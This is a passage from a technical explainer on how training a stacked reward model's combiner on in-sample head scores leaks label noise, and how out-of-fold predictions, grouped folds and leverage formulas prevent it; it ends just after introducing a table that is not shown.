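The least-squares weights depend on two sets of numbers: the variances and covariances of the head scores, collected in a matrix $M$, and the covariances between each head and the label, collected in a list $b$. The weights are $w = M^{-1}b$. In the example, $M$ is the same for in-sample and out-of-fold scores:

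$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b_{\text{in-sample}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b_{\text{out-of-fold}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Only head B's covariance with the label changes. It is 1 out of sample and 1.5 in-sample, where both the score and the label contain $e$. The extra 0.5 moves the combiner's weights from (1, 0) to (−1, 2). *A Leakage-Free Stacked Ensemble Method for Multiclass Classification* (Sharmila and Tiwari, 2026) also describes the leak as a covariance that is inflated on the training data and shrinks on test data.

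*An Evaluation of Linearly Combining Density Estimators via Stacking* (Smyth and Wolpert, 1998) gives a related argument for using held-out examples. When the weights sum to one, the error of a weighted sum depends only on how large the models' errors are and how they vary together. Both are defined on examples outside the training set, so a researcher with only one dataset has to hold some examples back to stand in for new ones. In the two-head example, head B looks four times as accurate as head A because its in-sample errors have a variance of 0.25 and head A's have a variance of 1, but on new responses head B's error variance is 1.25.

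The leak can't be detected from the sum of the weights. *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions* (2023) reports that Leo Breiman, who applied stacking to regression in the 1990s, consistently found that the best weights sum to about one. Here the correct weights and the weights fitted with leakage both sum to exactly one.

A leakage-free score should carry no further information about the noise in an example's label, given the response and the training data that leave the example out. Head B's out-of-fold score meets this condition, but its in-sample score doesn't, because it contains $0.5e$. *CORE-STACK+* (2026), a paper on stacking with a gate, defines a leakage-free second-stage input as one that is independent of the example's label, given the training data that leave the example out. Read literally, this rules out every useful head, because the definition doesn't hold the response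 constant and a good score has to correlate with the label.

### When no head is perfect

Real heads measure quality imperfectly, and their errors limit how well a combiner can isolate the label noise. Suppose each head also makes independent errors of variance 0.25 on both training and new responses. The table shows the combiner's weights when head B has absorbed half of the label noise and when it has absorbed a tenth.

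| Noise absorbed by head B | Scores used to fit the combiner | Weight on A | Weight on B | Error on new responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | In-sample | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Half | Out-of-fold | 0.57 | 0.29 | 1.14 |
| A tenth | In-sample | 0.28 | 0.65 | 1.13 |
| A tenth | Out-of-fold | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.11 |

When half the noise is absorbed, the combiner gives head A zero weight, though head A should have twice head B's weight. No weight is negative, so a developer could easily conclude that head B is simply better. When a tenth is absorbed, the weights are still clearly wrong, but the error rises by only 0.02. Wrong weights often add little error when the heads agree on most responses, because moving weight between them then changes few scores.

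If the heads had no errors of their own, absorbing a tenth of the noise would do as much damage as absorbing half. Least squares would give the heads weights of −9 and 10, which would multiply the small difference between them by ten, and the error on new responses would again be 2.

### Preference pairs and independent labels

The example also applies to preference pairs. If two responses differ by $\Delta s$ in quality and $\Delta e$ in rating noise, a preference label derived from the ratings, as in UltraFeedback, follows the sign of $\Delta s + \Delta e$. Head A's scores differ by $\Delta s$ and head B's in-sample scores differ by $\Delta s + 0.5\Delta e$, so weights of −1 on A and 2 on B rank every training pair as its label does.

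If $s$, $e$ and $e'$ are normally distributed, a combiner with those weights matches the label on about 67% of new pairs, while head A alone would match 75%. The gap is wider when they are measured against real quality, where head A ranks every pair correctly and the combiner ranks 75% correctly.

The damage depends on how much noise the two stages' labels share, and sharing prompts or responses is not enough to cause it. Suppose the second stage uses a separately collected rating whose noise has correlation $\rho$ with the noise in the first-stage rating of the same response. In the original two-head example, least squares on in-sample scores then gives

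$$w_A = 1 - 2\rho, \qquad w_B = 2\rho$$

The training error is $1 - \rho^2$ and the error on new responses is $1 + \rho^2$. At $\rho = 1$ these are the 0 and 2 found earlier. At $\rho = 0.2$ the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the error on new responses is only 1.04. At $\rho = 0$ the weights are correct, even though head B trained on the same responses and reproduces half of the noise in their first ratings. That noise does not help predict the second rating, so the combiner gives head B no extra weight for it.

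Preferences derived from the heads' own ratings are therefore the worst case, while fresh labels from different annotators should bring $\rho$ close to zero. Asking the same annotator or language model again may fall in between, because a rater who misread a claim in one response can make the same mistake in both labels. Unlike that mistake, a general taste for long answers also affects the labels of new responses. A head that reproduces this taste will predict those labels too, so out-of-fold scores would also reward it, even if length has nothing to do with quality.

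Reusing responses carries some risk even when the labels are independent. If a head has memorized its training ratings, its scores will agree with a second annotator's ratings of those responses, because both sets of ratings reflect real quality, but the head may still be useless on new responses. This is the lookup-table problem from Wolpert's noiseless setting. It could also affect Quan's DMoERM, whose stages share response pairs but no human labels.

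### Wrong weights, an overconfident scale and a memorizing gate

Wrong weights, such as the −1 and 2 in the example, change how much each head counts relative to the others, and so can change which response ranks higher. A combiner can also have a reward scale that is too large, whether or not its weights are in the right proportions, or a gate that fits individual training prompts. These faults can occur together, but they have different causes and need different fixes.

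The combiner's weights become too large, and its predictions overconfident, when it can rank its training pairs too well. In the two-head example, a training pair whose responses differ by 1 in $2B - A$ adds 0.31 to the Bradley-Terry loss. Multiplying both weights by five, to −5 and 10, cuts this to 0.007. The combiner ranks every training pair correctly, so scaling up the weights always reduces the loss, and they grow without limit unless the developer penalizes large weights or stops training early. On a new pair with the same difference of 1, the larger weights imply a 99.3% chance that annotators prefer the higher-scoring response, but the actual chance is about 61%.

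Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves all rankings unchanged, so ranking accuracy can't reveal this fault. Dividing the rewards by a number fitted on held-out pairs can correct the scale, but it leaves the weights in the same proportions.

Separate heads can have mismatched scales too. Thapa, Katwal and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Free Cross-Validated Stacking with Per-Architecture Calibration*, combined five image models that find seepage damage in photographs of flood defences. They argue that without correction the most overconfident model would dominate the combiner regardless of its accuracy, so they rescaled each model's scores with one number fitted on out-of-fold predictions. This made the weights comparable but left test accuracy unchanged, perhaps because a learned weight can already compensate for a head whose scores are uniformly too large. The weight can't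 compensate when a head is more confident on the combiner's training examples than on new ones.

Smyth and Wolpert note that the original proposal for stacking allowed weights that depend on the input, so a gate is a form of stacking. But a gate can memorize prompts even if its head scores are all out-of-fold, because it also takes the prompt's backbone features as input. Suppose annotators chose the wrong response in one training pair, and a verbosity head happens to score that response higher. If the thousands of backbone features are enough to identify the prompt, the gate can reduce its loss by giving the verbosity head more weight on that prompt alone.

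A sufficiently flexible gate can match a pair's label whenever at least one head does. If 19 heads were independent coin flips, at least one would agree with the label in all but about one in 524,000 pairs. Real heads agree with one another much more than that, and all pairs from the same prompt must share one set of weights, so a gate like ArmoRM's has far less room to fit noise. Out-of-fold head scores don't prevent this kind of overfitting, because the gate learns labelling mistakes directly from its own training labels. *CORE-STACK+* therefore proves its pipeline leakage-free only on the condition that the pipeline refits its gate parameters and blending weights for each held-out part of the data.

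### Experiments on in-sample and out-of-fold training

Researchers often state the rule against in-sample scores without testing it. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) calls training on held-out data "conventional wisdom". *AutoGluon-Tabular* (2020), which describes a widely used tool that builds stacked models automatically, calls out-of-fold predictions critical and warns that in-sample predictions could amplify overfitting.

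Many published comparisons measure a different effect. Sharmila and Tiwari measured the benefit of combining two models. On the larger of their two datasets, their out-of-fold stack classified 81.7% of malware samples correctly, compared with 79.3% and 71.8% for the two models alone. Thapa and colleagues found no such benefit. Their out-of-fold stack scored 0.681 for overlap with the true damage, and the best single model scored 0.694. They attribute this to the correlation between the models' errors, which averaged 0.89. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* tested whether out-of-fold stacking itself inflates test scores. It found a slight deflation of 0.22 standard deviations, not the predicted inflation of more than 0.3.

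The closest test is in *A Robust Stacking Framework for Training Deep Graph Models* (Chen, Mueller and colleagues, 2022), which classifies research papers in a citation network and products in a shopping network. The method trains several layers of models, each of which receives the predictions of the layer below. One version trains every layer on out-of-fold predictions, while another trains each layer on predictions for examples that the layer below has already seen. Some versions also smooth the predictions across neighbouring items in the network, in up to four steps.

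| Smoothing steps | Papers, out-of-fold | Papers, in-sample | Products, out-of-fold | Products, in-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.70% | 54.14% | 62.28% | 62.05% |
| 1 | 66.25% | 64.57% | 74.18% | 72.61% |
| 2 | 69.34% | 67.37% | 77.07% | 74.61% |
| 3 | 70.01% | 68.08% | 78.11% | 75.79% |
| 4 | 70.43% | 68.72% | 78.76% | 76.86% |

Out-of-fold training gave higher accuracy in all ten comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.5 points. The smallest gain, for products without smoothing, is within the reported margin of ±0.35. The rows without smoothing are most relevant to reward models, which usually score each response separately.

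The leak may not account for the whole gain. To make out-of-fold predictions, Chen and colleagues trained several copies of each model on different parts of the data. At test time they averaged the copies' predictions, which can improve accuracy even without a leak. They note that averaging usually helps little on large datasets, so the leak plausibly explains most of the gain, but this doesn't show exactly how much. Their upper layers were also flexible models that received the original features, so they could exploit copied labels more than a weighted sum of head scores could. A cleaner experiment would use the same first-stage models at test time in both versions and change only the scores the combiner trains on.

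## How do out-of-fold predictions stop the leak?

Out-of-fold predictions let the combiner learn from all the training data without using the heads' in-sample scores. The developer splits the data into folds and, for each fold, trains a copy of every head on the other folds. Each copy then scores only the fold it left out. This takes extra training, and it fails if related examples end up in different folds.

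### The procedure for a reward model

Suppose the training data contain prompts, several rated responses to each prompt, and preference pairs made from those responses. With $V$ folds, the developer takes these steps:

1. Assign each prompt at random to one of the $V$ folds, and put all its responses, ratings and pairs in that fold.
2. Train a copy of every head on the ratings outside fold 1.
3. Score the responses in fold 1 with these copies, then repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other folds.
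4. Build a table with a row for each preference pair and a column for each head. Each entry is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score.
5. Fit the combiner to the table.
6. Retrain every head on all the ratings, and apply the fitted combiner to the retrained heads' scores.

Let $s_k^{(-v)}$ be the copy of head $k$ that leaves out fold $v$, and let $v(i)$ be the fold that contains pair $i$. The table entries are

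$$z_{ik} = s_k^{(-v(i))}(x_i,y_{c,i}) - s_k^{(-v(i))}(x_i,y_{r,i})$$

The developer then fits the combiner with the Bradley-Terry loss as before. With five folds on UltraFeedback, each copy would train on responses to about 51,000 prompts and score the responses to the other 12,800.

The final heads could score pairs without a leak if the responses have no ratings, as with ArmoRM's pairs from HH-RLHF. It is still better to put these pairs in folds and score them with the copies, so that every row of the table comes from heads trained on the same amount of data.

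### Why all responses to a prompt belong in one fold

Each UltraFeedback response appears in three of its prompt's six possible pairs. Suppose a developer assigns the pairs to five folds at random and trains each copy on the ratings of every response in its pairs. When the pair of responses A and B is left out, there is only a 4% chance that A's other two pairs are left out with it. The other 96% of the time, the copy has trained on A's rating, so its score for A is in-sample.

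Assigning single responses to folds removes that leak but creates a smaller one in the opposite direction. The copy of a head that scores response A has usually trained on the rating of B, the other response in the pair. If the two responses are similar, an error that made B's rating too high also raises A's score, and vice versa. The difference between the two scores then shifts in the opposite direction from the errors in the preference label, so the combiner gives too little weight to flexible heads.

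A rater's misunderstanding can shift the weights in the opposite direction. Suppose a rater wrongly believes that the answer to a math problem is 12 and rates two responses highly for saying so. A head trained on one of them can learn to score the other too highly, and the preference label contains the same mistake.

Keeping the whole prompt in one fold prevents all three problems. It also means the same copy scores both responses in a pair. Scores from different copies can differ by a constant, especially if the developer trains the copies with the Bradley-Terry loss, but the constant cancels when one copy supplies both scores.

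Statisticians apply the same rule to other grouped data, such as repeated measurements of one patient. In *Practical considerations for specifying a super learner*, Phillips, van der Laan and colleagues (2022) require related observations to stay in the same fold and count each group as one observation when calculating sample size. By that count, UltraFeedback has about 64,000 observations for the combiner, although it contains 340,000 pairs.

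Near-duplicate prompts need the same treatment. A dataset may contain paraphrases or translations of one question, or several conversations with the same opening, and two datasets may share prompts. Thapa and colleagues, who worked with photographs, generated five synthetic versions of each training image and tagged each one with the identifier of its original. Whenever an original was in the left-out fold, they removed its synthetic versions from the training data. A developer who generates new prompts from old ones can record the source in the same way. For collected prompts, the developer has to search for similar text and group the matches before making the folds.

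*Which Leakage Types Matter?* measured how much copies of test examples in the training data inflate test scores. With 10% duplication, the average inflation ranged from 0.37 standard deviations for naive Bayes, a very simple classifier, to 1.11 for decision trees, which can memorize single examples. Logistic regression had the second-smallest inflation. This suggests that duplicates do less harm to a linear head on frozen features than to a fully trained model, although the experiment used tabular data, not text.

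### Other steps that learn from the data

Developers often fit other steps before they train the combiner, such as rescaling scores, selecting features or choosing when to stop training. If any of these steps uses the labels in the left-out fold, information about those labels can leak back into the combiner's training data.

Mohammad and Meherab (2026), in *Regularized Meta-Learning for Improved Generalization*, make these choices within the second stage's own folds. For each fold, they fit the rescaling on the remaining data, use another round of cross-validation within that data to choose the penalty on large weights, train the combiner, and then predict the left-out fold. But they remove redundant first-stage models before this loop, ranking them by their errors on all the labels. *CORE-STACK+* is stricter and also requires refitting the threshold for removing models in each fold.

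How much this matters depends on the step. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* measured the effect on the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a measure of ranking accuracy where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rescaling on the full dataset changed AUC by at most 0.005. Using the test data to decide when to stop training inflated AUC by 0.008 on average, and using the test data to choose among model configurations inflated it by 0.040. Selecting features on all the labels made almost no difference in typical datasets but added 0.018 where there was more than one feature for every ten examples. Reward heads can easily be in that range. ArmoRM's HelpSteer heads have 4,096 features and about 35,000 ratings, or 1.2 features for every ten ratings.

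For a reward model, the most likely mistake is to stop training each head copy when its accuracy on the left-out fold peaks. The developer should instead choose the stopping point using prompts set aside from the copy's own training folds. ArmoRM's verbosity correction is less of a concern because it uses no preference labels, and recomputing it for each set of copies would take little compute.

### What the Super Learner theory guarantees

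van der Laan, Polley and Hubbard (2007), in *Super Learner*, proved that a combiner chosen with out-of-fold predictions does almost as well as the best combiner available. Their procedure is the one above, including the final retraining, and "super learner" is their name for the resulting model. The guarantee is an oracle inequality: it compares the chosen combiner with the one that an oracle would pick if it knew the true distribution of the data.

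Let $r_\alpha^{(-v)}$ be the model that combines the copies trained without fold $v$ using weights $\alpha$. Let $d(r)$ be its excess error, the amount by which its mean squared error exceeds the lowest error that any model could reach. If $\hat\alpha$ denotes the weights chosen from the out-of-fold table and $A_n$ the set of weights considered, then for every $\delta > 0$

$$\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} E\, d\big(r_{\hat\alpha}^{(-v)}\big) \;\le\; (1+\delta)\, E \min_{\alpha \in A_n} \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} d\big(r_\alpha^{(-v)}\big) \;+\; C(\delta)\,\frac{V\log n}{n}$$

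The left side is the expected excess error of the chosen combiner. The first term on the right is the oracle's excess error, multiplied by a factor that can be arbitrarily close to 1. The last term is the error added by choosing the weights from $n$ examples. For 64,000 prompts and five folds, $V \log n / n$ is about 0.0009.

The proof requires the examples to be independent draws from one distribution, which is another reason to treat a prompt and all its responses as one example. It also requires labels and predictions to stay within fixed limits, as ratings do. Van der Laan and colleagues note that the approach extends to other losses, but the Bradley-Terry loss has no upper limit. Capping the difference between two rewards at 5 in either direction would keep the loss for any pair below 5.01.

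The set $A_n$ must also be finite, and its size may grow no faster than a power of $n$. This is a mild condition for a weighted sum but a serious one for a gate. In the more detailed form of the bound, the last term is proportional to

$$\frac{1 + \log |A_n|}{m}$$

where $m$ is the number of examples in a fold. If each weight can take 100 values, a sum of 19 scores has $100^{19}$ possible settings, and with 12,800 prompts per fold the ratio is 0.007. A gate with 12,291 parameters has $100^{12291}$ settings and a ratio of 4.4. On labels between 0 and 1 the squared error can't exceed 1, so for the gate the bound promises nothing.

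"Asymptotically" means that the ratio of the chosen combiner's excess error to the oracle's approaches 1 as $n$ grows, provided the oracle's excess error shrinks more slowly than $\log n / n$. The theorem doesn't specify how large $n$ must be for the ratio to be close enough to 1. The required size depends on $C(\delta)$, which is finite but could be large. If $C(\delta)$ were 100, the last term for UltraFeedback would be 0.09 instead of 0.0009.

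The oracle is also limited to the heads it has. If all of them reward length, the best combination will probably reward length too, and the theorem will still hold. The guarantee doesn't cover responses unlike those in the training data. Phillips and colleagues explain that cross-validation estimates how a model performs on new data from the same distribution. Training a policy changes the distribution of responses, because the policy learns to write whatever the reward model scores highly.

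Van der Laan and colleagues also tested the method in one simulation by training six models on 200 examples and comparing their squared errors on 5,000 new ones. The best single model had 43% of the error of ordinary linear regression, and the combination had 22%. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients, the combination only matched the best single model.

The same simulation shows that the weights don't necessarily rank the heads by accuracy. A random forest with 71% of linear regression's error received a weight of 1.06, while a more accurate spline model, with 61%, received 0.05. Three linear methods with nearly equal errors received −0.73, −0.92 and 0.61. Van der Laan and colleagues attribute such weights to overlap between the models' predictions, so a reward model can have negative or lopsided weights without a leak.

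### From the fold copies to the final heads

The inequality applies to heads trained on a fraction $1 - 1/V$ of the data. Step 6 retrains the heads, so the reward model uses different heads from the ones that produced the table. The retrained heads are usually better, but some gain more from the extra data than others, so the best weights may shift.

Training the fold copies on less data than the final heads has a small effect in a simple case. Suppose quality has variance 1, and two final heads have independent errors of variance 0.25 on new responses. The best weight for predicting quality is then 0.44 for each head. Suppose also that head A's error doesn't depend on the amount of training data, while head B's error variance is inversely proportional to it. With five folds, head B's copies train on 80% of the data and have an error variance of 0.31, so the combiner learns weights of 0.49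 for A and 0.39 for B. Using these weights with the final heads raises the squared error from 0.111 to 0.112. With ten folds, the weights are 0.47 and 0.42, and the increase is smaller.

More folds reduce this mismatch. Phillips and colleagues recommend between 2 and 20, with more for small samples, where losing a fifth of the data hurts most. The tutorial *Super Learner* (2026), which shares its title with the 2007 paper, suggests 10 or 20 as typical and fewer for large samples. When a label is rare, both cap the effective sample size at five times the number of examples in the rarer class. A safety head trained on 20,000 responses, of which 300 are unsafe, would count as having 1,500 examples. Each fold should have about the same proportion of unsafe responses.

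Another option is to skip the retraining and average the copies' scores on new responses. Thapa and colleagues did this, but it creates a different mismatch, because the combiner trains on scores from single copies and then receives averages of five, which are less noisy. They tested two remedies. One used ten folds. The other was a nested design, in which five models, each trained on a different part of the remaining data, score each left-out fold and their scores are averaged, so the combiner learns from averaged scores like those it will receive later. The table shows the overlap with the true damage on 46 test images.

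| Design | Best single model | Plain average of five models | Fitted combiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five folds | 0.694 | 0.681 | 0.681 |
| Ten folds | 0.711 | 0.687 | 0.696 |
| Nested, five by five | 0.694 | 0.681 | 0.691 |

Ten folds improved the combiner by 0.015, but they improved the best single model by 0.017, so the gain probably came from training each copy on more data. The nested design is more informative because its plain average and best single model match those of the five-fold design. The nested design improved the combiner by 0.010, which is a rough estimate of how much the mismatch hurt the combiner. This estimate is uncertain because the test set is small and the researchers tuned the decision threshold for the five-fold combiner but not for the nested one. The nested design also has to train each model 25 times, instead of five, to fill the table.

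Individual copies can also be faulty. A few of Thapa and colleagues' copies gave background pixels a probability of about 0.08 instead of close to zero, which distorted that model's column in the table even though its accuracy looked normal. They checked every copy's out-of-fold scores and retrained the ones that failed. In a reward model, comparing the spread of each head's scores across folds would catch a similar fault. *AutoGluon-Tabular* and Chen and colleagues reduce the influence of any one copy by repeating the whole procedure with new random folds and averaging the out-of-fold scores, which multiplies the training compute again.

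A label still affects the rows of the table that belong to other folds. The rating of a response in fold 1 helps train the copies that score folds 2 to 5, and the combiner learns from all five folds together. *CORE-STACK+* doesn't count this as leakage, because its definition covers only an example's own label. The effect is mostly harmless. If rating errors on different prompts are independent, the error that enters another prompt's score isn't systematically related to the error in that prompt's label. The rows are no longer fully independent, but the in-sample advantage is gone.

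This dependence can still mislead a combiner trained on ratings. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a useless head outputs the average of its training ratings for every response. If there are two folds with average ratings of 3.2 and 2.8, each copy of the head is trained on one fold and scores the other, so every response in the higher-rated fold gets 2.8 and every response in the lower-rated fold gets 3.2. Least squares would give this head a weight of −1. Preference pairs avoid the problem because both responses in a pair get the same score, so their difference is zero.

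### What the alternatives cost

The amount of extra compute depends mainly on whether the developer trains the backbone along with the heads. If training time is proportional to the amount of data, training five copies on 80% of the data takes as long as four full trainings, and the final retraining brings the total to five. For a large language model, that is a lot of compute for better weights on a few scores. If the backbone stays frozen, the developer can compute its features once and fit every copy of the heads to the saved features, which takes much less compute.

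| Method | Cost in full trainings | Prompts for the combiner | Heads behind the combiner's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single split, 80% and 20%, no retraining | 0.8 | 20% | The same as the final heads |
| Five folds, then retraining | 5 | All | Trained on 80% of the data |
| Ten folds, then retraining | 10 | All | Trained on 90% of the data |
| Five folds, averaging the copies | 4 | All | Single copies instead of an average |
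| Exact shortcut for linear heads | 1, plus a matrix calculation | All | Trained on all prompts except one |

A single split avoids the leak with the least compute. The heads train on one set of prompts and the combiner on another, much as in DMoERM, which divides its human preferences 60 to 40. The combiner trains with the final heads, so there is no mismatch unless the developer retrains them. But the combiner gets only a fraction of the data, as *AutoGluon-Tabular* points out. With a fifth of the prompts, the random error in its weights is about 2.2 times as large as with all of them.

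Holding out a fifth of the data to train the combiner is often acceptable for a weighted sum. A fifth of UltraFeedback is 12,800 prompts, which is more than 670 for each of 19 weights. For the gate with 12,291 parameters, it is about one prompt per parameter, so out-of-fold predictions become much more attractive. Averaging the five fold models saves a training run but requires running five backbones on every response the policy writes. If the heads are linear and share one frozen backbone, this extra computation is unnecessary, because the average of five linear heads is itself a linear head.

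The shortcut in the last row gives out-of-fold predictions without training any copies. It works for heads fitted by least squares on frozen features, including ridge regression, which adds a fixed penalty on large weights. Let $\hat y_i$ be the head's prediction for example $i$ after training on all the data, $y_i$ the example's label, and $h_i$ its leverage, the weight that the prediction gives to the example's own label. The prediction of a head trained without the example is

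$$\hat y_{-i} = \frac{\hat y_i - h_i y_i}{1 - h_i}$$

To derive the formula, suppose the developer replaces the label $y_i$ with $\hat y_{-i}$, the prediction for example $i$ from a head trained without it, and fits the head to all the data again. The head trained without example $i$ has zero error on the new label, so least squares returns that same head, which predicts $\hat y_{-i}$. When an example's label changes, a linear fit's prediction for that example changes by $h_i$ times as much, so $\hat y_{-i} = \hat y_i + h_i(\hat y_{-i} - y_i)$. Solving for $\hat y_{-i}$ gives the formula.

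In the toothache example, a generous rater gave response B a 4 for safety, and the head trained on that rating scored it 3.5. If the leverage is 0.5, the left-out score is

$$\frac{3.5 - 0.5 \times 4}{1 - 0.5} = 3.0$$

A leverage of 0.5 is very high, and with a leverage of 0.02 the left-out score would be 3.49.

Leaving out one response at a time breaks the rule about keeping prompts together, but a grouped version of the formula solves this. For the responses to one prompt, let $e$ be the list of differences between labels and fitted predictions, and let $H$ be the small matrix that holds the leverages and the weights that the responses' predictions give to one another's labels. The differences after leaving out the whole prompt are

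$$e_{\text{left out}} = (I - H)^{-1} e$$

For example, two responses might have ratings of 4 and 2 and fitted scores of 3.4 and 2.4, a difference of 1.0. Each fitted score gives a weight of 0.2 to the response's own rating (its leverage) and 0.1 to the other response's rating. Leaving out one response at a time gives scores of 3.25 and 2.50, a difference of 0.75. Leaving out both together gives 3.30 and 2.41, a difference of 0.89. Leaving out one at a time shrinks the difference too much because each response's rating still pulls the other's score towards it.

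ArmoRM's linear heads on frozen features meet the conditions for this shortcut. Heads trained on the same responses with the same penalty have the same leverages, so one calculation works for all five UltraFeedback heads. The formula isn't exact for heads trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, quantile regression or early stopping. It also treats the backbone's features as fixed, so it can't remove anything the backbone learned from the combiner's labels in earlier training.

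The Super Learner guarantee doesn't extend to the shortcut on large datasets. Phillips and colleagues note that the theory requires the number of folds to grow more slowly than the number of examples, which rules out leaving out one example at a time when the sample is large. With 64,000 folds for 64,000 prompts, $V \log n / n$ is about 11, which makes the bound useless. The shortcut may still perform well, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it. A developer who wants the guarantee can instead fit linear heads five or ten times on saved features, which takes little extra computation.

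## When is it safe to train both stages on the same data?

Reusing the heads' training data for the combiner is safe if each head's score for a response contains very little of the noise in that response's own label. For a linear head on fixed features, a developer can calculate this share in advance: on average, it is the number of features divided by the number of ratings, or about 0.02 to 0.32 for ArmoRM's heads. No comparable formula exists for a backbone that has already trained on the combiner's labels, so developers need experiments to determine whether reuse is safe in that case.

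### How much label noise a linear head absorbs

A head fitted by least squares predicts each training rating with a weighted sum of all the training ratings. Let $F$ be the table of features, with one row for each of the $n$ ratings and one column for each of the $p$ features. The fitted scores are

$$\hat y = Hy, \qquad H = F(F^\top F)^{-1}F^\top$$

The leverage $h_i$ is the entry of $H$ that multiplies a rating in its own prediction. If rating $i$ contains an error $\varepsilon_i$, the fitted score for that response contains $h_i\varepsilon_i$. The leverages always add up to the number of features, so their average is

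$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i = \frac{p}{n}$$

The simplest head has only a constant feature and predicts the average of all the ratings. Each of the $n$ ratings then has a weight of $1/n$, so the leverages add up to 1. Each additional feature that isn't a linear combination of the others adds 1 to the total.

ArmoRM's heads take 4,096 features as input. The table gives the heads' average leverage $h$ and the variance of their errors against the ratings, assuming that the label noise has variance 1 and that real quality is a linear function of the features. The error variance is then $1-h$ on training responses and, by the leave-one-out formula, $1/(1-h)$ on new ones.

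| Heads trained on | Ratings | Average leverage | Error on training responses | Error on new responses | Share of the gate's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 34% |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.09 | 5% |
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.13 | 4% |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1.38 | 1.5% |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 1.46 | none |

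The UltraFeedback heads are almost as accurate on new responses as on old ones, but the Argilla-Capybara head's error variance is nearly twice as high on new responses. A combiner trained only on that head's in-sample scores cannot account for this difference.

These figures assume the heads are trained without a penalty on large weights. Wang and colleagues report using scikit-learn's linear regression solver, which normally has none. A ridge penalty $\lambda$ would replace $p$ with the smaller number $\sum_j d_j/(d_j+\lambda)$, where $d_j$ measures how much the features vary along the $j$-th independent direction. A direction with $d_j = \lambda$ counts as half a feature. Redundant features also lower the total, because only independent ones count.

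The figures also assume one row per rating. If the 15,000 Argilla-Capybara examples are pairs that each supply two rated responses, the leverage is 0.14 instead of 0.27. $p/n$ is only the average leverage, and a response unlike any other in the dataset, such as the only one in Welsh, can have a leverage close to 1.

For preference pairs, $p/n$ probably overstates the leak. Suppose two responses to one prompt both have leverage $h$, and each score gives a weight of $c$ to the other response's rating. The difference between their scores then contains

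$$(h-c)(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2)$$

Responses to the same prompt tend to have similar features, so $c$ is probably positive. With $h = 0.12$ and $c = 0.04$, the pair absorbs 0.08 of the noise.

The same division gives 0.07 for the Quantile Reward Model's largest heads, which Dorka limited to 60,000 ratings each. This figure is a rough guide at best, because those heads aren't trained to minimize squared error and have a penalty on their weights.

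### From leverage to wrong weights

We can use the earlier example with two imperfect heads to estimate how much harm a given leverage does. Both heads measure quality with independent errors of variance 0.25, and only head B fits noise in the combiner's labels.

| Noise absorbed by head B | In-sample weights on A and B | Out-of-fold weights on A and B | Extra error on new responses from reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
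| 0.017, as for UltraFeedback | 0.41 and 0.48 | 0.44 and 0.44 | Less than 0.001 |
| 0.117, as for HelpSteer | 0.25 and 0.68 | 0.45 and 0.43 | 0.03 |
| 0.273, as for Argilla-Capybara | 0.08 and 0.90 | 0.49 and 0.38 | 0.14 |

At a leverage of 0.02, training both stages on the same data makes little difference. At 0.12, the combiner's weights are badly wrong but its predictions are only slightly worse. At 0.27, the combiner gives a useful head almost no weight.

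These results are for a combiner whose training examples all come from head B's training data. ArmoRM's gate also trains on many pairs that a given head has never seen, which dilutes the leak. For a combiner with fixed weights, the average leak into a head's scores is the head's leverage multiplied by its dataset's share of the pairs. The average leak is 0.006 for UltraFeedback and about 0.004 for each of the other three datasets that the stages share. These values are similar because a small dataset gives its heads high leverage but also supplies few pairs.

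A gate can undo this dilution by giving the Argilla-Capybara head more weight only on Argilla-Capybara prompts, so the relevant figure for a flexible gate is closer to 0.27 than to 0.004.

The Argilla-OpenOrca head has the highest leverage of any head, but it leaks little because the gate trains on no OpenOrca pairs. Its scores on the gate's pairs are as noisy as they will be on new responses, so the gate can correctly learn to give it less weight.

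### What a trained backbone adds

The leverage calculation treats the features as fixed. A head's score is $\hat y_i = w^\top f_i$, and its full sensitivity to the response's own label has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial \hat y_i}{\partial y_i} = f_i^\top\frac{\partial w}{\partial y_i} + w^\top\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial y_i}$$

With a fixed backbone, the first part is the leverage and the second is zero. If the backbone also trained on the label, the label changed the features, so the second part can be large. Dividing 4,096 by the number of ratings does not give an upper bound on the second part.

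ArmoRM has this problem because its backbone had already been trained on most of the gate's preference labels. Any head that gives weight to the features learned from those labels will score the chosen responses higher, even if its own leverage is only 0.02.

A backbone that never trained on the combiner's labels avoids leakage but may have less useful features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, measured the difference on two image datasets. When they took a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained only a new last layer for each task, accuracy on the hardest group of test images was 88.7% for birds and 73.1% for hair colour. When they trained the whole network on the task before retraining the last layer, accuracy was 92.9% and 88.3%.

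### Retraining the last layer on old or new examples

The main experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues, who studied classifiers that rely on shortcuts, is the closest available test of a leak through the backbone. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so a network can classify most training images correctly from the background alone. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images break this pattern.

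The researchers first trained a whole network on such data. They then froze everything except the last layer and trained a new last layer by logistic regression, using a set with equal numbers of examples from each combination of bird and background. They drew this balanced set from the network's own training data in one version and from held-out data in another. The new last layer resembles a combiner because it is a small model trained on the outputs of a larger, frozen one.

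The other datasets are CelebA (hair colour in celebrity photographs), MultiNLI (whether one sentence contradicts another) and CivilComments (toxic online comments). The table gives worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any group.

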